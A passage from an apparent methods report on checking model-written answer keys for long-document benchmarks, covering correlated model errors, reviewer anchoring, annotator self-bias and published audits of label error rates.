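Having the critic reason step by step before giving a probability also improved their measure of efficiency by up to 22%. On most datasets, this worked better than having it attack the annotator's own reasoning. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these effects may be larger or smaller now.

A person may need many minutes to check one flagged label in a long document. The quotations from evidence recall are useful again here, because a person can resolve a flag much faster when it comes with a passage and a page number.

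### Testing a review before using it

An author who wants the model to rewrite labels can first try the review on labels that people have already checked against the documents. The false-alarm rate is easier to estimate than the repair rate, because most labels are right. If a review spoils none of 300 right labels, its true false-alarm rate is very likely below 1%. If it spoils 15, the rate is around 5%. At that rate, when 96.5% of the labels are right, the review would spoil more labels than it repaired even if it repaired every wrong one.

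The repair rate is harder to estimate because wrong labels are rare. If 96.5% of labels are right, a set of 300 contains only about ten wrong ones, and finding 50 would take more than 1,400 labels. Planting errors would be quicker but would probably make the review look better than it is, because Tsui's results suggest that models are much worse at catching the errors they really make than planted ones.

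Another check, which needs no extra labels, is to count how many labels the review changes. When Stav and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 reconsider its clues in a word game, it changed the clue in about 99% of turns, and its scores fell. They suggest treating such a high revision rate as a sign that the prompt or the task needs changing. If human checks suggest that 4% of an answer key's labels are wrong and the review changes 10% of all the labels, at least six in ten of the changes were to labels that were already right.

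## Adding checks by other models and by people

A second model can expose a mistake that the annotator model makes every time, because the second model's answer will differ from the label. But if both models make the same mistake, their agreement will make the wrong label seem more reliable.

### Two models and one wrong label

Suppose a table in Alder's report gives revenue of $3.9 million for the parent company in the first column and $4.8 million for the whole group in the second. The annotator model reads the parent's column instead of the group's and labels Alder's revenue as $3.9 million. A second model whose errors are unrelated to the first's will almost certainly give a different figure, but if both models tend to read the first column, both will give $3.9 million.

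Suppose the annotator model and a second model each get 100 of 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions wrong. If their errors are independent, the second model is wrong on 10 of the annotator's 100 errors and picks the same wrong option in about a third of those. If their errors are shared, it might be wrong on 60 of the 100 and pick the same wrong option in 60% of those.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
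|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 810 | 860 |
| Only one model wrong | 180 | 80 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 7 | 24 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 3 | 36 |
| Questions on which they agree | 81% | 90% |
| Wrong labels among those | 0.4% | 4.0% |

Even with shared errors, the second model is useful because it exposes 64 of the 100 wrong labels and gives the author only 104 disagreements to look into. But 36 wrong labels get through instead of three. The models also agree more often when they share errors, so a high agreement rate doesn't show that the labels are good.

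### How often models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions from a public leaderboard called Helm. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

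Choosing a model from another company reduces shared errors only modestly. After adjusting for accuracy and other factors, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about two percentage points more often than models from different companies on Helm, and about seven points more often on the other leaderboard. Accurate models shared more of their errors than weak ones did, even across companies.

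Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judge models decide which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. At an error rate of 8%, one model is therefore wrong on about 60% of the questions that another gets wrong, the figure in the table above.

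Hossain and colleagues also estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. For the three strong models, ρ was 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models had a ρ of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

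Some of these apparently shared errors may come from mistakes in the reference answers. When a reference answer is wrong, every model that answers correctly is counted as making the same error. If 3% of the reference answers were wrong, the three strong judges contradicted all of those, and their other errors were independent, their measured errors would still have a correlation of about 0.36. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the reference answers at random barely changed the correlation among the small models, but those models already make so many errors that a few more hardly affect it.

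An author can use this effect to find bad labels. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions that people had written and legal experts had reviewed. Of the ten questions that the fewest models got right, one had a faulty option, which read "thirty percent (10%)". Most of the others had low scores for different reasons, such as a missing document or a court ruling too recent to be in the models' training data. So someone should check a label when nearly all the models' answers differ from it, but the models may still be wrong.

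Taking a majority vote is riskier. In the Colombian test, models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on 14.1% of the questions, voting missed a correct answer that at least one model had given.

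Agreement between models is still some evidence that an answer is correct. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), the consensus of several models beat a single model acting as verifier on all seven benchmarks. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that disagreement between models from different families helps identify wrong answers. However, on one test where the checking model was barely stronger than the model it checked, disagreement was slightly worse than chance at identifying them.

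Choosing a weak second model is a poor way to avoid shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of strong models and those of small open-weight models. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so they would also have disputed a large share of correct labels.

None of these experiments involved labelling long documents. Models answered the Colombian questions from memory, so they may have shared gaps in their knowledge. With the document in front of them, models may share fewer errors, or they may all overlook the same footnote. No one appears to have measured how often models make the same errors in that setting.

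### How LongBench Pro divides the work

For LongBench Pro, Chen and colleagues used several models without letting them vote. The models propose questions and possible parts of an answer, and people decide which are right:

1. **Drafting.** Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B draft questions about a document, three at a time. Each question comes with an answer, the reasoning behind its design, and a step-by-step solution that cites the text.
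2. **Verification.** An annotator checks the solution against the document. If the answer is wrong or the solution relies on invented facts, they discard the question unless a small edit can fix it. They also run the question through all five models and usually discard it if every model gets it right.
3. **Selection.** The annotator keeps the best question, or moves on to another document if none passes. An expert reviews each question that the annotator keeps and returns it for revision if it fails.
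4. **Answer review.** Once the team has standardised the wording, two annotators independently check each component of the answer, such as each company on a list. To find omissions, they look through the answers of five strong models for components that the label lacks.
5. **Ruling.** If either annotator has any doubt, an expert decides whether the document, the question or the answer is at fault and whether to rebuild the question.

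The team had 12 experts and 51 other annotators. The experts had at least a year of annotation experience and two months of training with long texts.

The fourth step deals with omissions that evidence checks miss. Suppose a label names four loss-making companies and one of the five models also names Elm. The annotator then has to check only Elm's report, instead of reading all eleven in case the label missed a company. But if all five models overlook Elm, nothing prompts the annotator to look for it. The procedure relies on people to remove wrong items, but it relies mostly on at least one model to find each missing item.

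### The comparison on 50 documents

Chen and colleagues tested the approach by having people alone, models alone, and people and models together write questions for the same 50 documents. Three experts gave every question 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of five criteria: fit to the task, dependence on the right amount of text, difficulty, realism and correctness of the answer. The average scores were 0.961 for joint work, 0.948 for people alone and 0.896 for models alone. The experts' agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.76. (Kappa is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement.)

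The overall score is misleading for an answer key because correctness makes up only a fifth of it. On correctness alone, people and models working together did best, and people working without models came last because their omissions lowered their score slightly more than the models' fabrications lowered theirs. Chen and colleagues show these results only in a chart, without exact numbers. Much of the models' overall deficit came from lower scores on difficulty.

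The difficulty criterion also works against the correctness criterion. A question gets full marks for difficulty if at most one of five models answers it correctly, so a bad label can lose a point for correctness and gain one for difficulty.

Joint work scored only 0.0125 higher than people alone. If the spread that Chen and colleagues report with each average is the standard deviation across 50 questions, that gap is about 1.4 times its standard error and could easily be chance. The gap between joint work and models alone is much too large to be chance. Chen and colleagues were also testing their own method, and they don't say whether the experts knew how each question had been produced. Their result is good evidence that unchecked model drafts are worse overall, but only weak evidence that joint work beats careful people on quality. The stronger argument for joint work is that it saves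 time on long documents.

### What the human reviewers see

Loong's experts had the full documents to search, but reviewers for other benchmarks sometimes see much less. Jubair, Omayrah and colleagues (2025), in *LC-Eval*, describe one such case. Their benchmark has 7,903 questions in English and Arabic, on texts from about 4,000 to over 128,000 tokens. GPT-4o wrote the questions and answers, and for two of the four tasks it also scored them and kept only those with high marks. Three people then reviewed each question, and it stayed in if at least two accepted it. What they could check depended on the task:

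| Task | Questions | What the reviewers saw |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about several documents | 2,366 | Summaries of the documents |
| Questions in one language about a text in the other | 2,385 | An excerpt of up to about 1,000 words |
| True and false claims about a book | 800 | The whole book |
| Multiple-choice questions about a book | 2,352 | A summary of the book |

For about 60% of the questions, then, the reviewers worked from summaries, and GPT-4o had written the multiple-choice questions from summaries too. If a summary named the wrong murderer, the label would repeat the error and all three reviewers would accept the question. Adding a fourth reviewer wouldn't help, because the reviewers would share the error, as two similar models can.

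Even with independent reviewers, the two-of-three rule helps only if each reviewer catches most of the errors. If each accepts a wrong label with probability m, the label passes with probability m² × (3 − 2m). That is about 3% if m is 10%, but 20% if m is 29%. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), an annotator who checked image labels with known answers accepted 29% of the wrong ones. The test had only 14 wrong labels, so the true rate could be much lower or higher.

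People also miss more errors when errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that in one experiment, people missed 51.1% of targets on average when 10% of the items were targets. At that miss rate, 52% of wrong labels would pass the two-of-three rule, so three reviewers would do slightly worse than one. Wrong labels may be rarer than 10% in a good answer key, which would make them even easier to miss.

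The rule does protect correct labels well. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of them, at least two out of three will reject the same correct label less than 1% of the time. This matters because careless reviewers can be too strict as well as too lenient. For *M4FC* (2025), a fact-checking dataset, pairs of crowdworkers checked labels from GPT-4o and often marked correct ones as wrong. A later manual check of the whole test set found only 0.7% of labels incorrect, close to the share that both crowdworkers had rejected.

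*XL-DocBench* has the strictest of these checks. The model's answers remain provisional until an expert has marked the evidence and answered the question again from the full documents. The expert can correct the label or remove the question. Of 3,550 candidate questions, 2,104 (59.3%) passed. In LC-Eval, about 91% of the questions about several documents passed human review. *XL-DocBench* also removed ambiguous questions and those a model could answer without the documents, so the difference between these rates doesn't measure how many labels were wrong. But an expert who has to find the answer can notice a wrong label that a reviewer with a summary cannot detect.

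### Whether reviewers correct a label or defer to it

A reviewer who sees a proposed answer may shift their own answer towards it, which psychologists call *anchoring*. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this effect in an experiment with 410 crowdworkers, mostly using 200 excerpts from community conversations about health and vaccines. Five people chose themes for each excerpt from a fixed list, either unaided or after seeing GPT-4's suggestions.

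Without suggestions, a majority of the five people chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked. With suggestions, this rose to 81–87%, and telling them that the suggestions came from AI didn't prevent the increase. Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4's F1 was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The score rose because the suggestions had made the answer key more like GPT-4's output.

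Anchoring also makes reviewers agree more often. Only 8% of GPT-4's themes were chosen by all five people when they worked unaided, compared with 38% when the suggestions were already highlighted on the screen. High agreement among reviewers who have all seen the same label is therefore poor evidence that the label is right. The suggestions didn't save time, although people who saw them also had to answer an extra question.

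A model's suggestions can anchor experts too. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) had four policy experts assign topics to the paragraphs of interview transcripts. The experts working unaided assigned 44% of the topics that GPT-4 had assigned, and those who saw its suggestions assigned 71%. Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts worked faster with the suggestions, at 225 words a minute instead of 96.

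An earlier stage of the same experiment is more relevant to omissions. Two of the experts drew up a list of topics after seeing GPT-4's list, and the other two worked without it. Those who had the list mostly regrouped or deleted its topics and added few of their own. All four then agreed on a final list, which included five topics that GPT-4 had missed entirely. Those five came from the experts who hadn't seen its list. Two people in each group is a tiny sample, but a reviewer given a list of four loss-making companies could easily check those four without looking for a fifth.

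Both experiments used GPT-4 and tasks with no single right answer, so the danger is probably smaller for factual labels than they suggest. A person who isn't sure which theme fits has little reason to reject a plausible suggestion, while a wrong revenue figure contradicts the report. Some of the added agreement may also have come from suggestions that helped people notice themes they had overlooked. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students corrected many of the wrong labels that a much older model had suggested for tweets.

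*Bias in the Loop* (2025) tested people on a more factual task, checking values that an AI system had extracted from tables of emissions data. When they had to supply the right value for each one they marked as wrong, they made fewer corrections and missed more errors, apparently in part to save work. People with a less favourable view of AI were more accurate because they left fewer errors in place.

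No one seems to have run such an experiment on labels for long documents. Reviewers may well be more tempted to defer to those labels, because disproving one can take hours and accepting it takes seconds. An author can limit the effect by having reviewers answer some questions before they see the label. If that would take too long, reviewers can flag a doubtful label without correcting it, and someone else can find the right answer, as the experts do in LongBench Pro.

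## Whether a model-written key favours the model that wrote it

Some wrong labels pass every check, and they don't affect all tested models equally. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and that two models each answer 80% of the other 940 questions correctly, for 752 points each. One is the annotator model. It makes many of the same mistakes when it takes the test, so it repeats 42 of the wrong labels and gets a point for each. The other model repeats only six. The annotator model scores 79.4% and the other model 75.8%, though they did equally well on the questions with correct labels.

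The size of the lead depends on how many labels are wrong and how much more often the annotator model repeats them:

undeserved lead = share of wrong labels × (share the annotator repeats − share the rival repeats)

In the example, that is 0.06 × (0.70 − 0.10), or 3.6 percentage points. Correcting the key might put the rival ahead, because the annotator model got at least 42 of the 60 mislabelled questions wrong. It could score at most 77.0% against a corrected key, while the rival could score up to 80.6%.

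### How to measure self-bias

A high score on its own test doesn't prove that a model has an unfair advantage, because the test may be easy or the model may simply be good. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, therefore compare the model with others on two tests. They divide its score by the average score of a set of reference models on the same test, which gives its relative performance. Then:

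self-bias = relative performance on the model's own test − relative performance on a human-made test

Suppose a model scores 84% on its own test, where the reference models average 70%, and 66% on a human-made test, where they average 60%. Its relative performance is 1.20 on the first and 1.10 on the second, so its self-bias is 0.10. On its own test, that equals seven percentage points, a tenth of the reference models' 70% average.

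Yuan and colleagues had seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, write tests in mathematics and language understanding, and all seven took every test. The human-made tests for comparison were MATH and MMLU-Pro. Average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

Some models had probably seen the human-made questions in training. A statistical check found signs of this for two of the seven models in mathematics and four in language understanding. Seeing the questions in training raises a model's score on the human-made test, which makes its self-bias look smaller and the other models' self-bias look larger. The two effects should largely cancel in the averages, but the figures for individual models are less reliable.

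Yuan and colleagues then split self-bias into three parts and measured each one separately:

| Part | What the test consists of | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Human-written questions that the model has reworded, with human labels | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Choice of questions | The model's questions, with the wording and labels from another source | 0.025 | 0.008 |
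| Wrong labels | Human-written questions, with the model's labels | 0.092 | 0.055 |

The parts add up to more than the measured total, so they must overlap. Wrong labels account for 67% of the parts' sum in mathematics and 80% in language understanding.

The "other source" in the second row should have been people, but that would have taken too much work, so the row uses OpenAI's o3-mini instead. If o3-mini made the same mistakes as the model that wrote the questions, some of the wrong-label effect would also show up in that row. The third row is safer because it uses only questions and labels that people had already written.

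There is also a mathematical reason to expect self-bias. Suppose model A answers a question with 12 in 70% of its attempts and 15 in the other 30%, and model B does the reverse. If A writes the label and later takes the test, its two answers match with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. If B writes the label, A matches it with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. Yuan and colleagues prove that, averaged over a group of models, models match their own labels at least as often as they match labels from the group as a whole. The advantage grows with the squared differences between the models' answer probabilities and disappears only when those probabilities are the same for every model.

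This is true whichever answer is correct, but only on average. If A gives 12 in 60% of its attempts and B always gives 12, A matches B's label 60% of the time and its own only 52% of the time. If two models always make the same mistakes, a key written by either one gives neither an advantage over the other, but it favours both over a third model that doesn't make those mistakes.

### Mixing annotator models

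*Silencer* also offers a remedy, which uses several annotator models and has four steps:

1. **Pooled attributes.** Each model lists the topics and other attributes it would use to vary its questions. Every model then draws on the combined lists, so its questions depend less on its own preferences.
2. **Cross-paraphrasing.** A randomly chosen model from the group rewords each question.
3. **Label calibration.** All the models answer each question. The model that wrote the question then reads their answers and reasoning and decides on a final label.
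4. **Weighted combination.** The final test takes more questions from some models than from others. The weights start out equal. A program compares the scores on each model's test with the scores on the combined test, gives more weight to the tests that agree best with it, and repeats this until the weights settle.

The table shows how far self-bias fell at each stage:

| Test | Mathematics | Language understanding | Commonsense reasoning |
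|---|---|---|---|
| One model's questions, no remedy | 0.121 | 0.080 | 0.110 |
| After steps 1 to 3 | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.093 |
| Several models' questions in equal shares | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| Several models' questions with weights | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

When a second way of generating the questions was added, self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009 on average. The correlation between models' scores on the generated tests and their scores on human-made tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

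Most of the improvement came from mixing questions from several models, and dilution explains much of it. If seven models contribute equally, each writes a seventh of the questions, so a self-bias of 0.10 on those questions averages out to about 0.014 over the whole test. With three models it would be about 0.033. The measured values for equal shares were 0.008 with seven models and 0.031 with three.

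Label calibration hardly improved the accuracy of the labels. With o3-mini as the judge, accuracy rose from 0.877 to 0.892, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's labels became slightly less accurate. So a mixed key can be almost free of self-bias while about one label in nine is still wrong. Those errors still lower the scores of models that answer correctly, but they favour one annotator model less than before.

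People who build long-document benchmarks could get most of this benefit by dividing their documents among several annotator models. The full procedure uses about 30% more tokens than ordinary generation.

### When the model also scores the answers

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied models that write a test and also judge the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages: Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models translated the texts into English, and the model that had written them scored the translations. The table gives the average rank of each translator, where 1 is best:

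| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | **1.22** | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | **1.22** | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | **1.12** |

Each model ranked itself first. At most one can be the best translator, so at least two of the three tests gave the wrong winner.

Xu and colleagues measure self-bias as the rank a model gives itself minus the average rank the other two models give it, so a negative number means the model favours itself. Self-bias was −0.26 for Gemini, −0.29 for GPT-4.1 and −0.55 for Claude. When the models only wrote the texts and a separate program scored the translations, the figures shrank to −0.12, −0.24 and −0.09. Xu and colleagues conclude that the biases from writing and scoring compound, but the two don't simply add up. When GPT-4.1 only scored translations of human-written texts, its self-bias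 was −0.44, larger than when it did both jobs.

The other models' rankings are an imperfect substitute for the true ranking. If Claude is the best translator and the other two models underrate it, some of its apparent self-bias is accurate judgement. That can't explain all three results, since every model put itself first and only one can be the best.

Much of the bias from writing seems to come from repetitive text. Gemini and GPT-4.1 sometimes repeated the same phrases over and over in Bemba and Aymara, and each handled its own repetitive texts better than the other models did. When the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, self-bias was no more than 0.15 in either direction. On open-ended chat prompts in English, it was close to zero for Gemini and Claude, but −0.21 for GPT-4.1.

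This cause matters less for long-document benchmarks, which mostly use human-written documents in English or Chinese. The model writes only the questions and labels.

Xu and colleagues also found that such tests can be reliable when the models being compared are much weaker than the one that writes the test. All three frontier models ranked Gemma 3 27B first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3-32B third. None of these three had written or scored the test, so self-bias could not have raised their scores. The result supports using a strong model's test to compare weaker models, but it provides little evidence about comparisons between the annotator model and a close rival, where a few points can decide the order.

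### What changes when the label comes from a document

The models in *Silencer* had no document to consult. They labelled a mathematics problem by solving it, then had to solve it again in the test. A gap in a model's knowledge was therefore likely to affect both answers in the same way.

In a long-document benchmark, the annotator model can look up the answer, and it often labels a short chunk while the tested model has to read the whole text. The two can therefore make quite different errors. In ETHIC, GPT-4o had correctly labelled most of what it got wrong on the whole texts when it was given the chunks.

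How much self-bias remains depends on what caused the wrong labels:

- **Slips** are unlikely to recur. If the annotator model once copied 4.8 million as 8.4 million, it will probably read the figure correctly in the test, and it will lose the point just as its rival does.
- **Habits** may well recur. A model that takes revenue from the parent company's column instead of the group's could do so both in a single report and in a bundle of eleven.
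- **Omissions** can go either way. A model that ignores footnotes will leave the same companies off its list both times. But if it missed a company because one chunk cut a sentence in half, it may find the company when it sees the whole text.

Document-based keys can also have fewer wrong labels, which limits the annotator model's undeserved lead. Suppose the annotator model repeats 70% of the wrong labels and its rival repeats 10%. The undeserved lead is then 7.2 points if 12% of labels are wrong, roughly the rate in *Silencer*. It is 1.6 points if 2.7% are wrong, the rate Chen and colleagues found in LongBench Pro after people had checked the drafts. A document-based key that people haven't checked may have a much higher error rate.

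The formula covers only wrong labels. A model could also gain from the choice of questions, for example if it fills the fact table with the kinds of facts it is good at finding. *Silencer* found that this gain was small. No one seems to have measured it for long documents.

### The overlap of roles in Loong and LongBench Pro

In Loong, GPT-4o wrote labels and was also one of the models tested, and GPT-4 scored the answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro still came first overall, with 55.4 points to GPT-4o's 53.5. This result doesn't rule out a bias towards GPT-4o, because Gemini's lead might have been larger without one.

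Document length explains much of Gemini's lead. GPT-4o could take in only 128,000 tokens, and Wang and colleagues left out any document that would have exceeded a model's limit, so GPT-4o had to answer the longest questions without some of the evidence. The next table gives GPT-4o's score minus Gemini's at each length for two types of question. Comparison questions are all about financial reports, from which GPT-4o had extracted the facts. About three-quarters of the chain-of-reasoning questions are about court judgments or academic papers, where the answers could come from official records.

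| Length in tokens | All questions | Comparison | Chain of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–50,000 | +7.0 | +9.4 | +10.9 |
| 50,000–100,000 | +2.8 | +5.3 | −2.8 |
| 100,000–200,000 | −5.1 | −2.3 | −13.3 |
| 200,000–250,000 | −19.6 | −19.1 | −35.6 |

GPT-4o led overall at the two lengths where it could read everything. If its own wrong labels were the reason, it should have done relatively better on comparison questions, but among the shortest texts it didn't. Its lead was slightly larger on chain-of-reasoning questions, only about a tenth of which were about financial reports. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also beat GPT-4o on the shortest comparison questions, by 69.1 to 64.3.

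The second row shows the pattern that self-bias would produce, with GPT-4o ahead on comparison and behind on chain of reasoning. But the two question types require different skills, and at these two shorter lengths each type has only 60 to 143 questions. GPT-4o also led Gemini on NoCha, by 55.8 to 48.1, and people wrote most of that benchmark's claims. So GPT-4o may have been better at documents that fit into its input.

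None of this tests whether GPT-4 was a fair judge, because a preference for the style of another OpenAI model would have raised GPT-4o's scores on every type of question, including those with labels from official records. However, GPT-4 was given the label when it scored answers, which leaves less room for a preference about style than scoring a translation does.

LongBench Pro has more overlap between the models that wrote the key and the models tested, but it also has better protection against bias. The five models that drafted the questions and answers took five of the top six places among the 46 tested. Their high ranks may not reflect bias, because Chen and colleagues chose them for being among the strongest models available. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which drafted nothing, came fifth with 67.4 points, ahead of one of the drafters, Qwen3-235B, with 67.0.

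In the human audit of 300 questions, faulty labels changed the overall score by only 0.96 points out of 100. That is too little to explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's six-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it could change the order of models less than a point apart, such as several near the top.

The difficulty filter may have put the five drafting models at a disadvantage, because annotators usually discarded questions that all five answered correctly. A direct check for favouritism would compare each drafter's score on its own questions with its score on the others' questions. Chen and colleagues' main results break scores down by language, length, task and difficulty, but not by drafter.

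### The closest direct tests

No one appears to have published a test of self-bias on a benchmark of long documents. The closest experiments use short documents or passages.

*Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) compares model rankings on human-made and model-made questions. GPT-4o wrote 100 questions and answers for each of four document collections, with average document lengths from about 500 to 4,300 words. The researchers then tested systems that search the documents and pass the relevant passages to a language model.

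When the systems differed only in how much text they retrieved, the human-made and GPT-4o-made tests mostly ranked them in a similar order. When the systems used different models to write the answers, the two tests' rankings often disagreed and were sometimes nearly reversed. GPT-4o was one of the five answering models, and van Elburg and colleagues suspect that its style may have given it an advantage.

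They didn't isolate self-bias, though. GPT-4o's questions were also simpler and more specific than the human ones, which could change the models' ranking without any self-bias. The rankings disagreed even on measures that ignore the label, so wrong labels can't be the whole explanation. And with only five models, swapping two adjacent models in the ranking lowers the rank correlation from 1.0 to 0.8.

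A cleaner design keeps the questions the same and changes only the labels. Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025) did this for search engines in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*. People and GPT-4 had both rated how relevant the same passages were to the same queries, so the researchers could score each search system against either set of labels.

GPT-4's labels raised the scores of all types of system. Systems built on GPT models gained an extra 0.032 on a common measure of search quality that runs from 0 to 1, and this extra gain was unlikely to be due to chance. On a second measure, the extra gain was 0.018 and could easily have been due to chance. Systems that combined GPT with T5, an older Google model, gained 0.027 less on the first measure than systems that used neither. Rahmani and colleagues conclude that the labels distort the systems' absolute scores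 more than their ranking.

This is some evidence that self-bias can persist when the annotator model is given the source text, though the bias may then be small. But the experiment covers a single collection of 82 queries, and rating a passage's relevance takes more judgement than reading a revenue figure. The systems were also only related to the annotator model, so the overlap was weaker than when a model takes a test it labelled itself.

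Several of Majurski and Matuszek's models both wrote questions from passages and answered them, which is close to the data needed to measure self-bias. Their main results, though, are correlations with human-written questions.

It's also unclear whether stronger models are less affected. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites earlier research in which smaller models favoured data they had generated and larger ones didn't. In Xu and colleagues' translation experiment, however, three of the strongest models of 2025 all ranked themselves first. The 2026 paper avoids the problem by starting with known facts and using templates to turn them into documents. No model has to write the text or extract the labels, but the documents are artificial.

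An author with real documents could measure self-bias by having two models label the same questions separately. Both models then take the test, and a program scores them against each key. Suppose model A leads model B by five points under A's key but trails by one point under B's. Any real difference in ability is the same in both comparisons, so the six-point change comes from the keys, and the average self-bias of the two models is three points. This method requires no human labels, but finding mistakes that both models make still requires a human-checked sample.

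## Measuring the errors left in a finished answer key

Audits of released benchmarks have found anything from under 3% to over 40% of labels wrong. The rates vary partly because people made some keys more carefully than others, and partly because auditors chose and counted the labels they checked in different ways.

### What audits found

Of the audited keys, MedCalc-Bench's is the most like Loong's fact table. The benchmark tests whether models can calculate medical risk scores from a patient's notes. GPT-3.5 matched the notes to calculators, GPT-4 extracted facts such as age and laboratory values, and scripts computed the labels. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate all 1,047 test labels from the notes alone, five times each. They generally accepted a new label if at least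 four of the five runs agreed. This produced 887 new labels, 286 of which contradicted the original. They estimate that at least 27% of all 1,047 test labels are probably wrong or impossible to compute.

Physicians then worked out the answers to 50 of the most disputed questions. They agreed with the new label in 37 cases and with the original in 10, so a label isn't necessarily wrong when Gemini contradicts it. If the original label were also right in a fifth of all 286 cases, the error rate would be about 22%. Errors among the 160 labels on which the runs disagreed could raise it again.

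GPT-4 had misread some facts, in one case apparently confusing haemoglobin with albumin. Some questions had no answer, such as one that applied a correction for high blood sugar to a patient with low blood sugar. Some scripts had the wrong formula. One counted part of a coma score twice, which can affect every label the script computes. Template scripts like Loong's are simpler, but each one is still worth testing on a case worked out by hand.

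Ye and colleagues estimate that the original labels understate the accuracy of frontier models by 16 to 23 percentage points. However, they scored most answers against Gemini's labels, which may favour models that make the same mistakes as Gemini.

LoCoMo tests memory of conversations that average about 17,000 tokens. Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) found 99 of the benchmark's 1,540 labels wrong, or 6.4%. Twenty-four of these attribute a statement to the wrong speaker, and another names a Ferrari 488 GTB, although the conversation shows only "a red sports car". The three annotators in *LazyMem* (2026) separately found 19 wrong labels among 314 questions, or 6.1%.

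*Ground Truth First* (2026) describes LoCoMo's key as extracted from generated dialogues, so it is unclear how much of the key a model wrote. LoCoMo's judge model, GPT-4o-mini, may be a bigger problem than the key. Penfield Labs gave it a deliberately wrong answer to every question, and it accepted 62.8% of these answers.

No one appears to have published a random audit of an unchecked, model-written key for documents of 100,000 tokens.

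The highest error rates come from two benchmarks for translating English into formal logic. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, found errors in 117 of the 275 entries in FOLIO's validation set (42.5%) and in 42 of the first 100 entries in MALLS's test set. These similar rates don't show that people and models make equally many mistakes, because FOLIO can't be treated as a purely human key. Brunello and colleagues describe both benchmarks only as "partially human-curated". GPT-4 wrote MALLS, and the benchmark's creators said that humans had checked the test set.

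The two audits also counted errors in different units. Each MALLS entry is one sentence, while 73 of FOLIO's entries are stories of about six sentences, and one faulty sentence makes the whole story count as faulty. FOLIO's entries contain about 640 sentences in total, so if each faulty entry has only one faulty sentence, the error rate per sentence is about 18%.

Brunello and colleagues scored three models before and after correcting the labels. The scores are accuracy in percent:

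| Tested model | FOLIO, original | FOLIO, corrected | MALLS, original | MALLS, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9 | 74.2 | 66.0 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 47.5 | 58.5 | 52.1 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4 | 61.5 | 49.0 | 68.0 |

On FOLIO, Gemma's lead over GPT-4o-mini grew from 2.5 points to 12.7, so the faulty key had hidden most of the difference between them. The gains may not all come from better labels, though, because Brunello and colleagues also corrected the lists of logical symbols the models were given to use, which may have made the task easier.

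Gemma's original score on MALLS, 66%, is suspiciously high. With 42% of the labels wrong, a model that made no mistakes would score no more than about 60%. Gemma must have reproduced some of the wrong formulas, perhaps because the symbol lists came from those formulas and steered it towards them.

### Sending people to the labels most likely to be wrong

Brunello and colleagues also tested a way to correct a key with less human work. A model reads each sentence and its formula and labels the formula right, wrong or uncertain. It can replace any formula it labels wrong or uncertain with its own version. People then review the uncertain entries first, then those labeled wrong, and finally those labeled right.

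In a simulation with a reviewer who never makes mistakes, FOLIO reached 90% accuracy after the reviewer had seen 20% of the entries, and MALLS after 5%. With the original entries in random order, the reviewer would have had to see 76% of them to reach 90% on either benchmark. These figures are for Gemma, the best of the three models tested.

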